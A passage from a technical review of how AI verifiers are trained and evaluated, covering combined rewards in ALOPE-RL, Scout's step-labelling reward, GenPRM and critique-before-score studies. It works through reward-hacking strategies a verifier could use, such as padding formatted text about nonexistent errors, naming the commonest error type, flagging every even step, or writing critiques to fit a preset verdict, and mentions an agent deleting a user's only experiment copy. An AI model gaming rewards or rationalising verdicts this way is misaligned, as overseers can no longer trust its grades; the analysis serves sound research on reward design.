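| Wrong score, real issues | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Both wrong | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Only one report in this group has real issues, so normalising each reward before combining them gives that success more weight. The reports with invented issues still have positive advantages, though. Separate normalisation gives different advantages to reports with only the score right and reports with only the issues right, but a report can still earn reward for one part without getting the other right.

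*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises the rewards separately for a different reason. When GRPO adds several rewards, the one that varies most within the group has the most influence. Suppose every score in a group is nearly right, so the score reward ranges from 0.9 to 1, while the issue reward is either 0 or 1. With equal weights, the issue reward then determines almost all of the advantage. In experiments on translation and instruction following, separate normalisation prevented models from exploiting one reward at the expense of the others. A drawback is that separate normalisation also magnifies small differences. If all the scores are within a point of the truth, the remaining gaps count as much as the difference between a real issue and an invented one.

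### Six rewards added together

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) added the rewards for scores and issues together to train small models to grade translations from English into Malayalam. Three annotators rated each of 5,000 translations from 0 to 100 and wrote short remarks about the errors. In one example, the source says that a new tax will make train passengers pay a bit more "to travel AC and first class". The translation leaves out that phrase, so it seems to mean that all fares will rise. Two annotators identified the missing phrase, and the third wrote "Missed some parts".

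DeepSeek-V3 expanded the remarks into a description of about 100 words and a list of error types. For the train fares, the only type is "Untranslated". The others are additions, mistranslations, fluency errors and a category for everything else. The verifier has to write a list of types, a description and a score, and the training method, ALOPE-RL, adds up to six rewards:

| Reward | What earns it | All six | Score and error types | Score only |
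|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distance | 1 minus the error in points divided by 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score range | A score in or near the right band, such as 51–70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Error types | Types in both lists, divided by types in either | 0.20 | 0.25 | – |
| Description | Similarity to DeepSeek-V3's description | 0.20 | – | – |
| Length | 60 to 140 words, with partial credit outside that range | 0.10 | – | – |
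| Format | All the required tags, with content | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

To see how the terms interact, suppose the annotators gave the train-fare translation an average score of 60. A verifier might score it 60 or 90, and might correctly report an untranslated phrase or wrongly report a mistranslation. BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning. Assume it gives 0.9 to the true description and 0.8 to the false one, and that length and format are fine.

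| Report | All six | Score and error types | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 60, untranslated phrase | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score 60, mistranslation | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Score 90, untranslated phrase | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Score 90, mistranslation | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

With all six terms, a report that gets both the score and the issue wrong still earns 0.61. That is harmless in itself, because GRPO uses only the differences between reports' rewards. But those differences don't match the weights. The two score terms have a total weight of 0.4, as do the two issue terms, yet a wrong issue lowers the reward by 0.22 and a wrong score by only 0.15. A score that is 30 points off still earns 70% of the distance reward, whereas a wrong error type earns nothing.

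Sindhujan and colleagues trained three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, sampling four reports per translation. They compared the models' scores with the annotators' average score using the Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's, measures how well two rankings agree.

| Rewards | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.543 | 0.148 | 0.233 |
| Score and error types | 0.571 | 0.283 | 0.225 |
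| Score only | 0.550 | 0.292 | 0.263 |

Gemma did best with the reward that included error types, while Llama and Qwen did best with the score-only reward. The researchers conclude that error types help a model that can use them, and that the description and length terms mostly add noise.

The evidence that adding error types helps is weak, because each figure in the table comes from whichever of two weightings worked better. Adding error types to the score terms raised Gemma's correlation from 0.485 to 0.571 with the weights listed above, but lowered it slightly, from 0.550 to 0.542, with equal weights for all the terms in use. Across the three models and two weightings, it helped in only two of six comparisons.

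Gemma's score-only results also differ by 0.065 between the two weightings. The main change in that case is the format term's weight, which rises from a tenth to a third and should not make a model better at judging translations. The difference may be chance variation between training runs. Gemma's best result with error types beat its best result without them by 0.021, about a third of that difference.

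### The annotators' remarks were in the input

In the main experiments, the verifier received the annotators' remarks along with the translation, in both training and testing. For the train fares, its input included the remark that "to travel AC and first class" was missing, so it only had to classify the error and decide how much it mattered, not find it.

The remarks had a much larger effect than the reward did:

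| System | Without remarks | With remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, untrained | 0.226 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.277 | 0.525 |
| Gemma 3, score and error-type rewards | 0.241 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 0.474 | 0.562 |
| CometKiwi, a trained translation metric | 0.474 | – |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning when the model could read the human remarks, and worse when it couldn't. Sindhujan and colleagues present 0.571 as the best result so far for this language pair, ahead of CometKiwi, which had no remarks to read. Without the remarks, the trained Gemma model falls far behind CometKiwi. The difference between 0.571 and DeepSeek-V3's 0.562 is not statistically significant.

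The researchers also trained Gemma on three other languages that had no human remarks. Without hints in the input, the better of two rewards beat supervised fine-tuning for Marathi (0.269 against 0.247) and Hindi (0.179 against 0.114), but not for Tamil (0.277 against 0.288). The reward with only score, error types and format matched or beat the six-term reward for Hindi and Tamil, and trailed it by 0.004 for Marathi. These results support dropping the description and length terms more than they support rewarding error types, because none of these runs used a score-only reward.

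The paper reports less about the issues than about the scores. On the Malayalam test set, the F1 for error types was 0.643 with the smaller reward and 0.621 with all six terms. The paper gives no such figure for the score-only reward, so it doesn't show whether rewarding error types made the predicted types more accurate. When the verifier reported no errors, the reference also listed none only about a quarter of the time, even though the verifier had the remarks in its input.

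### Explanations written to fit known labels

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used both addition and multiplication to combine rewards when training Scout. This 4-billion-parameter verifier reads the log of an AI agent's work, called a run, and labels every step right or wrong. A step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response, but only the thought and the action can be wrong. A wrong step must be a decision that changes something, not just a look at a file. It must also be wrong given what the agent knew at the time and lead away from solving the task.

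The researchers had 2,416 runs of agents repairing software or working in a terminal, with a label for every step but no explanations. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels, as Gao and colleagues had done with GPT-4, and asked it to analyse the steps one by one. If any verdicts differed from the labels, Gemini rewrote the analysis until they all matched.

As with Khalifa and colleagues' critiques, matching the labels does not guarantee that the reasons are right. Gemini is told that a step is wrong before analysing it, so it will give a reason even if it can't find the mistake. The researchers describe no separate check of the reasons.

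They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 1,904 of these analyses, then continued with GRPO on the same runs, sampling four analyses per run. The reward has two parts:

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if Scout correctly decides whether the run contains a mistake. If the run contains a mistake, $R_{\text{step}}$ is the recall on right steps (the share Scout accepts) times the recall on wrong steps (the share it catches). If the run has no mistakes, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 only if Scout accepts every step. An analysis that a program can't parse earns 0.

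### Why the step reward multiplies two recalls

For a run of 30 steps with mistakes at steps 12 and 19, the simplest reward would be 1 if all 30 labels are right and 0 otherwise. But if a verifier labels each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 30 right in only about 21% of attempts. For a run of 100 steps, the figure is 0.6%, so the rewards in almost every group would all be zero.

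Averaging the two recalls gives partial credit, but it also rewards a verifier that does nothing:

| Scout's labels | Right steps accepted | Mistakes caught | Average | Product | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step right | 28 of 28 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 of 28 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One false alarm, both mistakes missed | 27 of 28 | 0 of 2 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.30 |
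| One mistake caught, no false alarms | 28 of 28 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both mistakes caught, seven false alarms | 21 of 28 | 2 of 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All labels correct | 28 of 28 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Accepting every step would earn 0 under the product but 0.5 under the average, which is slightly more than a grader would earn by looking for a mistake and flagging the wrong step. It would also judge 93% of the steps correctly. Since 91% of the steps in the training data as a whole are correct, this strategy would be hard to beat under the average.

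However, the product brings back the problem of the missing signal. If none of the four analyses catches a mistake, all four products are 0, so Scout learns nothing from the group. Rahman and colleagues added the verdict term for this reason. Suppose a run contains a mistake, but three analyses accept every step and the fourth wrongly flags step 7. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, and the fourth analysis gets an advantage of +1.73. Scout learns that something is wrong with the run, but it also learns to flag step 7.

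Better analyses soon outweigh this lesson if any appear in the group. Suppose one of the three lenient analyses instead caught the mistake at step 12 and raised no false alarms. It would earn a reward of 0.65 and an advantage of +1.54, while the advantage of the analysis that flags step 7 would fall to +0.23. If all four analyses accept every step, there is still no training signal.

### Right step, wrong reason

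Scout's reward checks the locations of mistakes but not the explanations. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. If the annotators had marked that step wrong, a verifier could flag it, attribute it to a typing error in the command, and still earn the full reward. A user who trusted that explanation would correct the command without preventing the agent from deleting another experiment the next time it ran out of space.

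The labels also leave out some harm, because a step counts as wrong only if it gets in the way of the task. In a separate audit, a language model identified 65 unsafe actions in the runs, such as overwriting files or deleting databases. The annotators had labeled 54% of them as right. A verifier that correctly objected to an action labeled right would lose reward, and it would get none if the run had no marked mistakes.

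*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses a similar reward for errors in images. The verifier draws a box around the error, and a program divides the area this box shares with the reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. The reward is 1 if the result is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Drawing a box around the whole image therefore earns nothing unless the error fills most of it. The researchers also tried a simpler version in which the verifier only has to place a point inside the reference box. Both rewards check the location of the error but not the explanation.

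### Traverse and the results for Scout

To test how well models locate mistakes, Rahman and colleagues built Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 steps. The runs come from software repair, terminal work and data analysis in biology, and the longest has 200 steps. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

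The researchers tested six large models without special training. For each kind of task, the table shows the best result for identifying the step where the first mistake occurs and the best F1 for detecting whether a run contains a mistake. The last column shows the F1 of a judge that labels every run as containing a mistake, calculated from the share of the benchmark's runs that do.

| Task | First mistake located | Mistake detected (F1) | Always answering "mistake" (F1) |
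|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 26.8% | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| Terminal work | 32.3% | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Biology | 63.2% | 80.0 | 54.3 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. On software and terminal work, though, even the best models barely beat a judge that doesn't read the run (last column). Some were much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of the software runs with mistakes, and GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% but was wrong about two in five of the runs it flagged. The models were better at finding roughly the right place than the exact step. On software repair, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

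According to the paper, Scout locates the first mistake more accurately than much larger models. The researchers set aside 258 runs to compare Scout trained with supervised fine-tuning alone to Scout trained with reinforcement learning as well, but the text gives no figures for either version, so it is unclear how much the combined reward added.

The reward and the benchmark also measure different things. Failed runs in the training data average 6.4 wrong steps, and missing the first one lowers the reward no more than missing any other. If a run has six wrong steps and Scout mislabels only the first, Scout earns a reward of 0.88, but the benchmark counts its answer as a failure.

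An agent tries each task a few times, and Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct. A program then keeps the attempt with the highest estimate.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Attempt chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

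Scout's lead on Terminal-Bench is large for such a small model, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On the 500 software tasks, Scout is three tasks ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The gain over a single attempt also depends on which agent is used for comparison, since Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the software tasks on its first try.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout, which was trained only on software and terminal runs, can also locate mistakes in the biology runs. Using Scout to choose among 16 attempts at each biology task raised the success rate modestly, from 50.1% to 53.2%, but they give no figure for how often it finds the right step.

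The labels may be part of the difficulty. Of the 2,518 runs analysed, 588 failed without any single mistake that annotators could identify, and 343 succeeded despite one. By these counts, about two in five of the runs without a marked mistake failed. During training, Scout earned the full reward for accepting every step of these failed runs, which prepared it poorly for choosing the attempt that succeeds.

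### What each combination lets a verifier exploit

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking by the combined reward rather than any single part of it. Hacking occurs if a model that earns the highest possible combined reward does worse at the real goal than some model that earns less. The combination can go wrong even when every part is accurate by itself.

If the rewards are added together, a verifier can offset a low reward on one term with a high reward on an easier one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where the total reward rose while the answers became less accurate, because the model had learned to earn the rewards for format and length. ALOPE-RL's six-term reward gives format and length a fifth of the total weight, and a verifier can earn both in full by writing 100 correctly formatted words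 about an error that doesn't exist.

ALOPE-RL's error-type term is also easy to satisfy. For the train fares, a verifier could wrongly report that the translation leaves out the date, July 1. The type would still be "Untranslated", so the verifier would get full credit. It could also often earn credit by naming the most common type, mistranslation, every time, since 63% of the test translations contain one according to the reference.

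Multiplying the two rewards prevents this kind of trade, but it makes the checker's mistakes more damaging. Suppose the issue reward is 1 only if the checker confirms every cited issue, and 0 otherwise, and the checker wrongly rejects one real issue in ten. A report that cites one real issue loses its whole reward 10% of the time, and a report that cites three loses it 27% of the time. If one issue is enough to justify the score, the verifier gets the highest expected reward by citing only one. DeepSeekMath-V2 also multiplies the rewards, but this incentive is weaker there because its ratings allow partial credit.

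Scout's reward penalizes false alarms too lightly in long runs. In the 30-step run, a verifier that catches both mistakes and raises seven false alarms gets 0.83, while one that catches a single mistake and raises no false alarms gets 0.65. The F1 of the flagged steps reverses the order, with scores of 0.36 and 0.67. Each false alarm lowers the product only slightly in a long run because the product divides the number of false alarms by the large number of correct steps.

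A verifier that can tell that a run went wrong, but not where, could take advantage of this by flagging every even-numbered step. It would catch the mistake at step 12, miss the one at step 19, and accept half of the right steps. Its reward would be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.475, more than the 0.3 for making one honest but wrong guess. Runs without mistakes limit this strategy, because a single false alarm there reduces the whole reward to 0. Rahman and colleagues say that Scout's false alarms and missed mistakes stay in balance, so it may not have learned the strategy. A developer could also remove most of the incentive by replacing the product with the F1 of the flagged steps. This would lower the step reward for flagging every even-numbered step from 0.25 to 0.12, and raise the one for catching a single mistake without false alarms from 0.5 to 0.67.

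## Are scores more accurate when issues are written first?

A verifier that writes down an error before scoring can take that error into account in the score. A fair test of whether this makes scores more accurate compares two verifiers that differ only in whether they write issues before the score.

The two should also use the same amount of computation when they grade, because a critique can be longer than the solution it discusses, and a developer could use that computation for more candidate solutions instead.

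The kind of text matters too. Here are three things a verifier might write before it scores the flawed solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | x³ = 4x gives x = −2, 0 or 2. The solution has only 2. |
| General critique | The algebra is easy to follow, but the answer is incomplete. |
| Cited issues | Step 3: dividing by x loses x = 0. Step 5: −2 is missing. |

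Most experiments test free reasoning or general critiques rather than cited issues. If free reasoning improves scores, citing issues might too, but it might not, because free reasoning can reach the right score by solving the equation again without finding the faulty steps.

### A yes or no, with and without reasoning

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of verifier from Gemma models, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The first was discriminative. The second, a direct verifier, answered "Yes" or "No" immediately. The third went through the solution step by step before answering.

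The direct verifier did about as well as the discriminative one or slightly better, so reading the score from a token instead of an added output layer made little difference. The verifier that reasoned first did substantially better than the direct one. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison with the discriminative verifier, which also obtains its score in a different way.

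The paper's best-known figures compare the reasoning verifier with no verifier at all. The last column of this table shows how many times fewer solutions it needed to match the discriminative verifier:

| Task | One solution, no verifier | Best of 16 or 32, reasoning first | Fewer solutions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 5.0% | 45.3% | 1.5× |
| Grade-school mathematics | 73.0% | 93.4% | 1.2× |
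| MATH competition problems | 28.0% | 44.6% | 6.4× |

The word puzzles involve sorting words or joining their last letters. A program wrote flawless training critiques for them, so the puzzles are close to a best case. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the critiques for the grade-school problems. The verifiers tested on MATH were trained only on grade-school problems.

The same grade-school verifiers also chose among solutions to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Here the paper gives exact figures for both kinds of verifier:

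| Subject | Discriminative | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 90.6% | 91.1% | +0.5 |
| High-school mathematics | 74.8% | 76.1% | +1.3 |
| College mathematics | 53.0% | 56.1% | +3.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 50.0% | 53.5% | +3.5 |

The advantage is larger on harder problems but still much smaller than the gains in the first table. It also comes from averaging 32 critiques per solution, though on college mathematics even a single critique could outperform the discriminative verifier.

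The reasoning verifier also had the advantage of training on critiques that contained information the yes/no labels did not, because Gemini saw a correct solution when it wrote them. When Gemini wrote the critiques without seeing a solution, the share of grade-school problems solved with a 7-billion-parameter verifier fell from 91.7% to 87.8%. Some of the benefit of writing first may therefore come from this extra information.

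These critiques are close to cited issues because they go through the numbered steps and explain what is wrong. But the score can improve even when the critique includes incorrect issues. In one example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds up 7.5 hours, but then mixes minutes and hours by dividing 90 by 7.5, and answers 12%. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.84 and the reasoning verifier scored it 0.25. The reasoning verifier's critique correctly identifies the error in the division, but it also marks the sum as wrong because 90 minutes should first be converted to 1.5 hours, which the solution had already done.

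### Critiques from another model

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) tested general critiques. A language model wrote a short paragraph on how helpful and correct each response was. A reward model then read the response and the critique and gave a score. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of responses, with and without the critiques. The same language model also wrote critiques of the test responses.

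The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's 1,431 pairs about code and reasoning. Each column is a model from which the researchers built a reward model:

| Source of the critiques | Llama 2 7B | Command 35B base | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

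Good critiques helped the two base models a great deal. Critiques from a weak model lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy to below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Command R had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, and critiques from each of the six models tested lowered its accuracy on these pairs. On trick questions, though, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Command R's accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5%.

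Critiques also helped less as training data grew. Those from Command R+ helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 training pairs, and by about 200,000 pairs, reward models performed similarly with or without them. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Ye and colleagues conclude that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs.

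That equivalence counts only training pairs. The reward model also receives GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of every response it scores, so some of its accuracy comes from GPT-4 Turbo. This makes it unfair to compare the reward model with a verifier that outputs only a score and has no access to a stronger model.

The researchers also ran a simpler test, prompting a single model, Command R+, to rate responses from 0 to 10, either directly or after writing its own critique. On the same code and reasoning pairs, it scored the better response higher 6.7% of the time without a critique and 36.9% of the time with one. Both figures are below chance, probably because many pairs received equal scores, which count as failures. The critique may have helped partly by reducing ties.

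Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM, whose scores depend on their own critiques, also beat ordinary reward models on RewardBench.

### Grading each step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain from writing first, in *GenPRM*. They trained a process reward model to reason about each step of a mathematical solution, write a short Python program to check that step, and then answer "Yes" or "No". For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the same 23,000 examples to give only the answer.

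To label the steps, the researchers had a model complete each solution many times from each point. A sound step should not much reduce the share of completions that reach the right answer, so they labelled a step correct if that share stayed at or above 80% of its previous value. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then wrote the reasoning and the code. A language model also judged the steps, and the researchers discarded every solution where its labels disagreed with theirs, about half of the total.

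On ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step, the bare-score version reached an F1 of 60.0. GenPRM reached 75.2 with one pass and 80.5 with an average of eight passes. Most of the improvement came from catching more wrong steps.

The researchers also varied what the model wrote, in training and in use. Apart from the first row, all the results use eight passes:

| Text in the training data | Text written when grading | F1 |
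|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.0 |
| Code | Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 78.8 |
| Reasoning and code | Code, with its output | 66.5 |
| Reasoning and code | Reasoning | 79.3 |
| Reasoning and code | Reasoning and code, with its output | 80.5 |

The last three rows come from one trained model. Its F1 was 12.8 points higher when it wrote reasoning than when it wrote only code, so training on the reasoning does not account for the whole benefit. The model also has to write the reasoning when it grades. (Skipping a part it had learned to write may have hurt it, which would exaggerate this difference.)

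This experiment controls the examples and labels better than most, but the two versions still differ in two ways. GenPRM was trained on text written by QwQ-32B, which itself scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, while the bare-score version was trained only on labels. The base models had also learned to reason at length, and the bare-score version could not use that skill because it had to answer immediately.

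A bare-score verifier can make up much of the gap with more data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a discriminative model of the same size as GenPRM, reached 73.5 after training on about 344,000 examples, 15 times as many as GenPRM used. That is within two points of GenPRM's score from a single pass, though the base models and labels differ. As in the experiment with synthetic critiques, the written text seems to reduce the training data needed more than it raises the limit on accuracy.

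### Spending the same computation on more solutions

GenPRM writes a long analysis, while the bare-score version writes one token. When a verifier is used to choose among solutions, one that uses less computation leaves more for generating additional solutions.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off. Their alternative to a verifier was majority voting, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. If a system samples *S* solutions and writes *V* critiques of each, the total cost is proportional to

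$$C(S, V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where *λ* is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. This assumes that the same model writes both. The researchers set *λ* to 2 for fine-tuned verifiers and 1 for prompted ones. At *λ* = 2, checking 4 solutions 32 times each costs as much as sampling 260 solutions for a vote.

With a small budget, majority voting won in every setting. Each multiple in the table is relative to the computation that majority voting needed:

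| Verifier and test | To match majority voting | To beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8× | 128×, for a gain of 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64× | 512×, for 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256×, for nearly double the success rate |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16×, for 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 64×, for 1.7% |

AIME is a difficult high-school maths competition. Majority voting stops improving after about 128 solutions, but a verifier can still identify a correct answer that few solutions reach. This explains why verification outperforms majority voting when the compute budget is large, and why it helps most on hard problems. The MATH results use only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems.

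The crossover point also depends on the verifier. Fine-tuned verifiers needed up to 16 times less computation than prompted ones to reach the same result. These models are now old, and Singhi and colleagues expect generative verification to become more compute-efficient as verifiers improve.

A verifier that needs fewer solutions may not use less computation. In Zhang and colleagues' MATH result, the reasoning verifier needed about 5 solutions where the discriminative one needed 32. The formula implies that those 5 solutions, with 32 critiques each and *λ* = 2, would take as much computation as sampling 325. The actual amount was probably lower, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model checked solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

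Montgomery and colleagues compared generative and discriminative verifiers using equal compute. On AIME 2025, majority voting over 32 solutions got 66.6% of the answers right, while taking the solution with the highest discriminative score got 60.8%. Combining voting with the scores worked best. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score got 68.8% right, and a related rule that averages the scores and penalises rare answers got 69.1%.

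They compared these combined methods with Heimdall, a generative verifier that also takes the number of matching answers into account. With two critiques per solution, its best setting, Heimdall outperformed the discriminative methods only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem, slightly more than it takes to generate 32 solutions. With one critique per solution, it did worse than they did at every number of solutions tested, up to 128. When the budget was measured in time on a single GPU, the discriminative methods did better below 22.5 minutes per problem.

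The discriminative verifier's largest lead over Heimdall, 15.3 percentage points at 13.8 minutes, overstates its advantage. According to the paper's timings, Heimdall needs about that long to generate and check one solution, so it had nothing to choose from, while the discriminative verifier could choose among about 16. At 15.7 minutes, the lead was down to 2.8 points.

The verifiers compared also differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison shows which complete system a developer should choose at a given budget, but not whether writing a critique makes one model's score more accurate.

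Both studies rely on majority voting, which counts identical final answers. That works for a number, but not for an essay, a translation or a proof, where two good answers rarely match, so these crossover points do not apply to such work. They also do not apply when someone submits a single piece of work for grading, because there is no reason to generate alternatives.

### Does the score follow the critique?

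*CriticGen* puts the reason after the score, so the reason can't change the score. Removing the reasons from the training data changed the other evaluation measures only mildly. A verifier that gives its score first effectively scores without a critique, though training on critiques may still improve what it learns.

A critique written before the score can affect the score, but it may not. The model reads the whole solution before it writes anything, so its internal activations may already favour a verdict such as "invalid" when it starts the critique. It can then write a fluent critique to fit that verdict.

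Training can encourage a verifier to write issues that fit a predetermined conclusion. Teacher models often know the correct label when they write example critiques, so the verifier learns from explanations written this way. Rewarding only the score does not correct the problem.

In *JPO* (2026), a teacher model that was given the court's judgment wrote explanations to train a model that predicts criminal sentences. In early experiments, the teacher started from the judgment and justified it, but the researchers later required it to reason forward from the facts. With everything else unchanged, the model trained on the forward explanations predicted sentences better. When the researchers changed a case, it was also much more likely to change its conclusion in the legally expected direction. This supports putting reasons before the answer in training data, but the model predicts judgments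 instead of grading work.

The most direct way to test whether a score depends on the critique is to edit the critique and obtain the score again. Suppose a verifier has cited the division in step 3 of a solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x as an error and is about to give a 0. A researcher could delete the critique, replace it with one written for a different solution, or change it to "Step 3 is valid". If the score stays at 0 every time, it probably did not depend on the critique. If it rises to 1 after the last edit, the score depends more on the critique than on the solution, which helps when the critique is right but does harm when it cites an error that isn't there.

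Chiang and colleagues replaced their verifier's own critiques with GPT-4's. Its scores became much more accurate, so the scores clearly depended on the critiques. However, they had trained the verifier on those same GPT-4 critiques and scores, so it may have partly memorized which score went with which critique.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) edited both the verdict and the text in LLaDA, a fact-checking model. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could set the verdict in advance and let the model write the justification around it. When they forced a wrong verdict, LLaDA's justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer in 44% of cases. In another 37% it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it made up facts.

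In the reverse test, LLaDA was given the corrupted justifications and filled in only the verdict. Its verdicts were much less accurate than when it was given the dataset's correct justifications, which led to the right verdict 97.1% of the time. LLaDA normally settles on a verdict within the first few steps of writing, but the verdict still depends strongly on the justification. So a critique can be partly a rationalisation and still influence the score. Ordinary language models write in a fixed order and may behave differently.

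Other tests leave the critique alone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes changing only a cue that should not matter, such as a label attached to one of the texts. If the ranking changes, the judge relied on the cue, even if its explanation mentions only the quality of the writing. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) copies internal activations from a run in which the two answers have swapped places into the original run, then checks whether the verdict flips. For 39 of 41 judges, there was a layer where this flipped the verdict on most of the pairs tested. The activations were copied at the point where the judge gives its verdict. Copying them before the first word of a critique could show whether the verdict was already settled.

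### Which tasks benefit from writing first

The evidence is strongest for mathematics and code, where a grader has to check intermediate steps. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reached this conclusion by examining individual judgements. On questions of factual recall and short answers, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed, so reasoning added little. It sometimes made the judgement worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

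In results averaged over mixed tasks, reasoning before scoring sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench and found that turning on their reasoning mode raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as reasoning.

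*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that models prompted to give scores judged better without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons when the score was the average of the possible levels, weighted by their probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%. When the score was the most likely level instead, the gain was smaller, from 69.6% to 72.2%.

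The researchers' explanation is that reasoning makes the model too certain. Without a critique, a verifier might spread its probability over several scores for a flawed solution. After it writes that step 3 is invalid, it might put 99% of its probability on a score of 0. If it does the same for a much worse solution, the average score no longer separates the two. Zhang and colleagues' method of averaging over 32 critiques restores some of this information but takes 32 times as much compute. Part of the disagreement between the two studies could therefore come from how they read the score, and part from the Qwen3 models' specific training in reasoning.

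Strong models may also have less need for a written explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether a judge's separate scores for two answers agreed with its choice when it saw them side by side. Without a written explanation, agreement generally fell on easy pairs. On hard pairs, it fell substantially for many weaker models but stayed the same or rose slightly for a few of the best. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would still score perfectly.

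None of these experiments meets all the conditions for a fair comparison between citing issues and giving only a score. GenPRM comes closest for mathematics, but its text mixes free reasoning with checks of each step, and the score-only version uses far less computation. The gains from rewarding correct issues also don't show whether writing issues first makes scores more accurate, because the verifiers wrote reasons under both rewards.

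There is less evidence for essays and general answers. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes prompting GPT-4 and similar models to list an answer's strengths and weaknesses in bullet points before scoring it. The researchers did this because direct scores bunched together, but they did not measure how much more accurate the new scores were.

In translation, verifiers that list errors have mostly been compared with metrics that have different base models and training data. Juraska and colleagues built two versions of Gemma 3, one to give scores and one to list errors, which come close to allowing a fair comparison. But the versions are for different tasks, so the results do not show which would give more accurate scores.

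## What can cited issues do that a score cannot?

A student who sees a score of 0 for the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x learns only that something is wrong. If the verifier also cites the division by x at step 3, the student knows what to change, a teacher can check the claim by reading one line, and a developer can aim training at that step. A cited issue can therefore be useful even if it doesn't make the score more accurate.

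### Helping people find flaws

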